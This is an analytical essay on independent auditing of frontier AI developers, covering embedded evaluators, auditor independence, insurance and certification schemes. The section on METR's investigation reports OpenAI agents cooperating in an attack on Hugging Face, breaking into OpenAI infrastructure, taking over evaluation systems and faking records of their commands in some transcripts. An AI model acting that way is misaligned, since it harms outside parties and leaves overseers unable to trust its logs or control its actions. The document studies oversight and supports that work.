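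Redactions that hide failures would be much more damaging. If the strict auditor from the example writes the report but redactions make half of all failures look like passes, 95% of careful companies and 65% of careless ones will appear to pass. An apparent pass then raises a rival's belief that the company is careful from 0.4 to only 0.49, just too low to change the rival's conduct. The auditor should therefore state in the public version whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

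### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor mostly reviews past decisions, while an embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access and can follow a model's training, or a decision to waive a test, as it happens. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from METR, a non-profit, employee-like access in October. It was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

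*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members of the METR team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This matters to rivals, who would see only the good reports if a company could suppress the bad ones.

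In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people cannot vouch for the entire company, but they could check a few important claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. A rival could more easily use a specific finding, such as that every model passed a certain test before internal use, than a general impression of the company.

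OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A rival told that both companies have embedded evaluators would need to compare the terms before treating them as equally open.

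Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may never hear about problems that do not appear in any log.

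### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR had worked inside OpenAI before these agreements, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigation answered seven questions about the incident and did not judge OpenAI against set criteria, so it was not strictly an audit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

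The investigators had limited but deep access. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether OpenAI had given them a representative selection, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the main message board. This evidence let them describe how about 1,200 agents had come to cooperate and why some 700 of them joined the attack.

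The investigators could examine only the period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, explained in a post on Redwood's site the day after the report appeared that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

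There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model made errors, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. It also found that agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases it spotted were small, obvious experiments. An auditor of AI agents therefore can't assume that their logs are accurate.

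OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in the places METR had marked. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

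OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its inquiry, but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that nobody has independently investigated the events of 19 July, when agents took over active evaluation infrastructure. A rival can learn from METR's report how OpenAI's agents behaved for about a week in July. To predict how careful OpenAI will be next time, the rival would need to know whether the new safeguards work, which METR was not allowed to assess.

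Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and before its own report appeared, METR called for a more regular process. Under its proposal, companies would log such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the causes of the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

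### Old findings, scarce auditors and trade secrets

A developer can retrain a model or change its safeguards soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a strict audit has raised a rival's belief that the company is careful to 0.67, and each month there is a 5% chance that a careful company becomes careless. After six months the belief has fallen below one half, so an annual audit would support caution for only about half the year. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest, with findings lapsing when their assumptions no longer hold.

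This would take far more auditors than exist today. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delayed start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. For now, METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared auditor can apply the same standard to two rivals, making its findings easier to compare, but a flaw in its methods could mislead people about both companies.

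Sharing an auditor also makes developers worry that their secrets will reach a competitor. They can limit the risk by giving auditors monitored company devices, or by letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, much as companies do when negotiating a merger. Software can let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

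Even a timely and thorough audit may change nothing if the company is free to ignore it. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The Illinois Attorney General can sue over a breach of the Act, but an auditor might also find a dangerous practice that the company's framework permits. The proposed FRONTIER Act would at least require the largest developers to respond to recommended corrections.

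A duty to correct faults could also keep a failed audit from setting off a race. A developer with 60% confidence in its rival will be careful, but if the rival fails a strict audit, that confidence falls to 18% and the developer starts to race. If the rival had to correct the fault and the auditor confirmed the correction, the developer would have a reason to remain careful.

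## Keeping auditors independent of the firms they check

A clean audit report reassures a rival only if the same auditor would have failed a careless company. Auditors often have a financial reason not to fail anyone, because the firm they check also chooses and pays them.

### How leniency wins business

Suppose three firms offer to audit AI developers. Each developer picks one, pays its fee and can switch to another the following year. An auditor that fails a client may lose that client's future fees, while one known for finding few faults attracts new clients. The lenient auditor can also charge less, because it has already decided to pass the client and needs little evidence. Even if no auditor takes bribes, strict ones lose business until they relax their standards or leave the market. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that competition makes private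 auditing more lax, although supporters of private auditing expect competition to improve it.

Auditors can have ties to developers besides the fees for an audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an auditor's staff may still own shares in a developer they used to work for, or may later take a job at a company they have checked. An auditor may also sell its client other services. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

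A careless developer can get a pass even from strict auditors if it hires several in confidence and publishes only the best report. The strict auditor in the earlier example passed 30% of careless companies. If a careless company hired three such auditors, and they made their mistakes independently, it would get at least one pass 66% of the time.

Competitors have particular reason to worry about auditors' independence. A developer that has hired auditors knows how much influence it had over their scope, their access and the wording of the report, so it will assume that its rival had as much. It can't see whether the rival used that influence. Each may therefore suspect the other of having bought its result, even if both audits were honest. A careful company then gains little from hiring a strict auditor, because rivals will discount that auditor's report along with all the others.

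### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how badly this arrangement can corrupt audits, and whether a government can fix it, comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

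The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and air. The rules included common safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

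The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
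- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered re-checks at a sample of plants still under the old rules. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the re-checks. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

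| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still placed suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the old reports were bad because of the incentives, not a lack of skill.

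About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, mostly in their waste water, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to accurate audits. The regulator ordered power cuts or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

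The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because part of it comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The new rules also did not increase participation, since about 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were $7,300.

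### Credit ratings before 2008

Gujarat's auditors were mostly obscure, so they had little reputation to protect. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are few and famous, but they did no better. The companies and banks that issue securities usually choose and pay the agency. According to Weil, issuers before the 2008 financial crisis shopped for the agency that would approve their securities, which put competing agencies under pressure to be lenient.

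Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of biased ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds resold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Honest disagreement would not vary with the agency's business interests in this way, though this kind of comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

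Reforms after Enron's collapse and the financial crisis left the basic arrangement in place. US laws restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to the firms they assessed. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform did not require it. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required issuers to pay rating agencies up front.

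Payment up front stops a client from paying only for a good result, but the client can still hire someone else next time. The bans on result-dependent payment in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill don't prevent this either.

### Few auditors, few developers and disputed measurements

AI auditors would face the same temptations, so those chosen and paid by developers probably wouldn't stay strict. But Gujarat's remedy depended on conditions that AI lacks.

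In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. But only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI developer closely, and random assignment achieves less when every developer knows which two or three might come. Changing auditors often would also waste scarce knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. That seems right for AI too, although a long assignment gives the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

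With so few developers, a regulator also has little data on each auditor. An auditor that passes both of its clients in a year may be lenient, or may have had two careful clients. But with so few audits, the government could re-check all of them instead of a fifth.

Deciding what to re-check is harder for AI than for pollution. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, but AI evaluations are much less settled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents. Two honest auditors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. If a regulator paid them for agreeing with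 a re-check, they might learn to give the conventional answer.

Bonuses for accuracy, like those used in Gujarat, would work better for factual records, because a second auditor can confirm whether the logs are complete and whether the first auditor interviewed the people it listed.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest removes one source of pressure and leaves others.

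| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer cannot shop around or dismiss a strict auditor | Secret payments; political pressure on the regulator; too few auditors |
| A common fund pays | The auditor's fee does not come from its client | The developer may still choose the auditor and limit its access |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Long relationships; the hope of a job with the client | The next auditor still wants to please; experienced staff are scarce |
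| Auditor liability | A negligent report becomes expensive | Negligence is hard to prove; a small auditor cannot pay for a large disaster |
| Public re-checks | False reports come to light | They work only for claims that somebody else can verify |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer loses money if it is too lenient | Disasters larger than the insurer can pay for |

The experiment in Gujarat tested its four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work. If firms still choose their auditors, re-checks are a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency brings in clients. And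 an assigned auditor will skimp on the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

Rotation looks like a weak remedy by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, since the next auditor had the same reasons to be lenient. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it checks, would make hiring harder for AI auditors. METR founder Elizabeth Barnes has explained that the organisation competes with frontier developers for staff. A two-year wait would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Forbidding auditors to hold shares in the companies they check would restrict hiring less, though former employees often have to wait before they can sell theirs.

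Competing companies have set up a joint inspector before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe how the association became the first TÜV, part of a network of inspection bodies that now covers cars and medical devices. AI developers could also pay into a common fund, but if contributions were voluntary, a developer could threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

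#### Making an insurer bear the loss

Weil would go further and require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and promise to pay for harm the developer caused. It would have a reason to assess the risk accurately, because it would lose money on claims if its estimate were too low and lose the client if it were too high. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer during the policy, and could require the developer to fix faults to stay covered.

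Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, in 1894. They wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually those it could injure. He expects customers to do less to keep AI auditors honest, since people other than the customers bear much of the risk.

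Rivals could also learn from a published premium how an insurer, with its own money at stake, judges a company's precautions. They would have to allow for the company's size and the amount of cover, and the premium would reveal less about the most extreme risks. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $16 trillion, Weil's figure for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The expected harm is $160 million a year. But an insurer with $50 billion of capital can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it has little reason to charge for the rest.

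Weil acknowledges this limit. He proposes that insurers disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, and that the government oversee the risks that premiums do not cover. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe when the responsible company cannot pay all of it, much as American nuclear operators contribute after an accident at another operator's reactor. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want strict audits of its competitors. A careful developer might reasonably object to paying for a rival's negligence, especially negligence it had no power to prevent.

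Weil argues that insurers can price AI catastrophes without past losses to go by, though sceptics doubt it. He says insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before there was much experience of either, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. His case is convincing for accidents that an insurer could pay for, such as a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Precautions against such accidents should also make larger disasters less likely, but premiums alone would give developers too little reason to prevent them.

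### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

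Critics doubt that this is enough. The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's list of supporters does not name Open Philanthropy, but the list is incomplete. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Sacks has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties could make METR sympathetic to Anthropic, but they give Anthropic less power over METR than a client has over an auditor it pays. OpenAI has also let METR in, which suggests that it does not see METR as acting for Anthropic.

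METR depends more directly on companies' willingness to give it access. After investigating OpenAI, it admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected how it drafted its report. A legal right of access could remove that pressure in a way that donations cannot.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more familiar concerns. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and argued that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it had proposed in June. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That figure is not the price of a contract, although The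 American Conservative describes the arrangement as a payment of $1 billion over five years.

ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts the planned investment at about $200 million a year from each side. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's share, it would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue, based on its latest reported quarter, so that income alone would hardly make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. A bigger concern is their existing partnership, formed in 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients, because an unfavourable evaluation could hurt a product that Accenture helps those clients use.

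On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. AFP reports that they wanted to exclude any evaluator that is owned or governed by a frontier developer, does other significant business with one, or accepts payment contingent on its findings. Accenture's partnership seems to fail the second condition. In Anthropic's favour, the arrangement is not exclusive, and the company said from the start that it would bring in other evaluators.

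OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors show that a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and the non-profit Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral. These terms would still worry a competitor, because a company that chooses whom an auditor may interview can keep even an honest auditor from finding a problem.

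Control over publication has been just as contentious. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, weeks after both had endorsed evaluators' freedom to publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

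One proposal in the talks would have protected trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Each evaluator would then depend on a single company for access, and rivals would lose the advantage of a shared auditor.

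## Certification and licensed private regulators

Without certification, a developer with five rivals would have to read five long audit reports a year and decide how far to trust each auditor. Certification saves most of that work, because one body checks every company against the same standard and announces which ones meet it. The developer then only has to trust the standard and the body that applies it.

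### Four kinds of approval

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that an organisation or product meets a standard | The audit firm Schellman certified that Anthropic's management of AI meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | Official recognition that a body is competent to audit or certify others | An American accreditation board, ANAB, accredited Schellman to issue such certificates |
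| Registration | Entry on an official list, usually in return for giving information and accepting some rules | California's planned list of AI auditors |
| Licensing | Permission without which an activity is illegal, normally for those who pass a test of fitness | State medical boards license doctors |

From 2029, it will be illegal in California to carry out certain AI audits without registering. Auditors won't have to pass a test of competence to register, even though the requirement makes the registry look like a licensing scheme.

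### Why a careful company would want a certificate

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI models. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a carefully tested model and 40 for a carelessly tested one, and half the models on sale are carefully tested. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, 70. If a carefully tested model costs 80 to make and a carelessly tested one 30, the careful developer loses 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Customers then realise that only carelessly tested models are left, and the price falls to 40.

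A reliable certificate would let the careful developer charge 100, and the developer would gain from getting one if it cost less than 20. A careless developer would gain 60 from a certificate, so it would forgo one only if getting it cost more than 60, perhaps because it would have to carry out all the tests it had skipped. If the careless developer could get one for 20, both kinds of developer would hold certificates, and customers would go back to paying 70.

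A certificate is informative only if earning it costs a careful company less than a careless one. A high price isn't enough if every company pays the same. Michael Spence similarly argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that employers can infer something about ability from a degree only if able people find it easier to get.

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) draw on research into older schemes to describe two ways certification fails. A company may display the certificate without doing the work behind it, or it may do everything the scheme requires without achieving the scheme's purpose. Because AI changes quickly, they recommend building schemes around criteria that will stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as needed. This would keep certificates from going out of date, but criteria general enough to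 suit every model provide little information about any particular one.

Certification can change how rival developers behave even though they don't buy each other's models. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gains one unit by racing, whatever its rival does. A reward worth more than one unit, available only to careful companies, would outweigh that gain, just as a fine would. Since customers bear only part of the risk, insurers, public buyers or courts would probably have to provide some of that reward.

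### Privacy seals on the web

A certificate that careless companies can get easily may be worse than none. In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, relying largely on what the sites told it about their own practices. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

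The seal probably attracted untrustworthy websites rather than making websites worse. An untrustworthy site needs a seal more than a site people already trust, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, did not show the same pattern, which suggests that weak checks were at fault rather than seals as such. TRUSTe could object that its seal covered privacy policies and not everything in the tests. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping the annual reviews it had promised in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

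Frontier developers are few and well known, so a weak certificate is less likely to mislead their rivals than a seal was to mislead shoppers. The same selection could still happen, for example if a company rushed to get an easy certificate after an embarrassing incident.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known AI certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether its models are safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard behind it, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. The company must assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, but a company can omit some if it justifies doing so.

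A certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full assessment after three years. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Google's certificate covers AI products in its cloud business, and Amazon and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI services.

The standard does not limit a model's capabilities or require a minimum score. Each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified developers could make opposite decisions about releasing the same dangerous model. A certificate also covers only the activities it names, so one for cloud products gives no assurance about experiments in a research laboratory.

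An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a rival only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones could obtain it. A rival that was 40% confident that a developer was careful would become only 41% confident on learning that it was certified. The certificate is more useful as preparation for a serious audit, because a company with clear responsibilities and complete records is easier to examine. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, a company can follow the standard faithfully without achieving what outsiders hoped the certificate meant.

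### Europe's conformity assessment

The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets legal requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

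For most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself, so the CE mark amounts to the provider's own legally binding statement that the system complies. An outside inspector, known as a notified body, must take part for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices when existing safety laws require one. General-purpose models don't go through the process unless a company builds one into a high-risk system. The process therefore tells a frontier developer little about how a rival trains its next model.

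The process is also late. Providers were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were not ready. An amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, put the first of the new standards, on quality management, out for public comment in October 2025 and were aiming to have the main ones available by the end of 2026. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption.

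Outside inspection is no guarantee either, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors found out in 2010. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system for years, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that medical device certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. Newer EU rules on medical devices require surprise visits. AI companies can also hide work before an announced visit, by pausing an experiment or moving it to computers outside the inspection.

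### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors first. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a registry for them, and SB 813, which creates a more demanding status for those with proven expertise.

#### AB 1405

Under the text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do may fall outside that definition, so a specialist evaluator might not have to register.

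Auditors must tell the agency which standards they use and justify any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit, but must turn down the work if another interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't audit systems or controls they helped build.

The law restricts movement between auditors and developers. Nobody may work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An individual auditor also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can accept a job the day after the audit ends, so the hope of being hired could still influence the report.

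Each report must state what the auditor examined and found, how the company could fix any faults, and whether it followed its own safety rules within the audit's scope. It must also disclose any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor has to give the report only to the company, so competitors won't see it unless the company publishes it or another law requires disclosure.

Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate and refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or object. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

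#### SB 813

Under SB 813, an AI auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result of its assessment. It can lose its status for conflicts of interest, misleading statements, weak cybersecurity or poor work.

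The scheme does not require auditors to seek IVO status, or developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. These reports help a developer's rivals judge its auditor, but the law does not require them to include findings about particular developers.

SB 813 began as something much stronger. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that private bodies, designated by the Attorney General, would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that failed their requirements. Legislators also reduced what a developer would gain:

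| Version | Effect if a model injures someone |
|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification is a defence to liability |
| Amended version | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| Law as enacted | An audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes another abandoned version, in which a state commission would have set a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, neither of which is in the final law.

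The defence in the first version would have been a large reward for certification, but if certifiers were lax, a careless developer could have bought protection from lawsuits. The final wording leaves the reward uncertain. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a company in court if it listed a fault that the company failed to correct. This might help separate careful developers from careless ones, which have more to fear from a written record of their faults. But where audits are voluntary, a careless developer can decline to be audited.

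Rivals could then learn something from a company's refusal to take part, but only once most careful developers had chosen to join. Before that, a company without a report from an independent verification organization (IVO) may be hiding something or just saving money.

Under SB 813, the agency must also accept existing audits where possible, if they meet its requirements. Mondaq mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as one source of audit work that could be reused. Reusing audits avoids paying twice for the same checks, but the agency would have to make sure that a management certificate is not accepted in place of an examination of the models.

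#### Executive Order N-9-26

The laws gave the agency until January 2028 to write the IVO rules and until January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which made both deadlines earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives the registry deadline as 1 May in one passage and 1 December in its list of deadlines. The December date is more likely because it matches Asianet Newsable's account. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

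The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on tougher measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify companies' safety documents. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Gillian Hadfield as one of four outside advisers. She had co-written the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers and spent years developing a more ambitious plan for private regulation.

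### Regulatory markets

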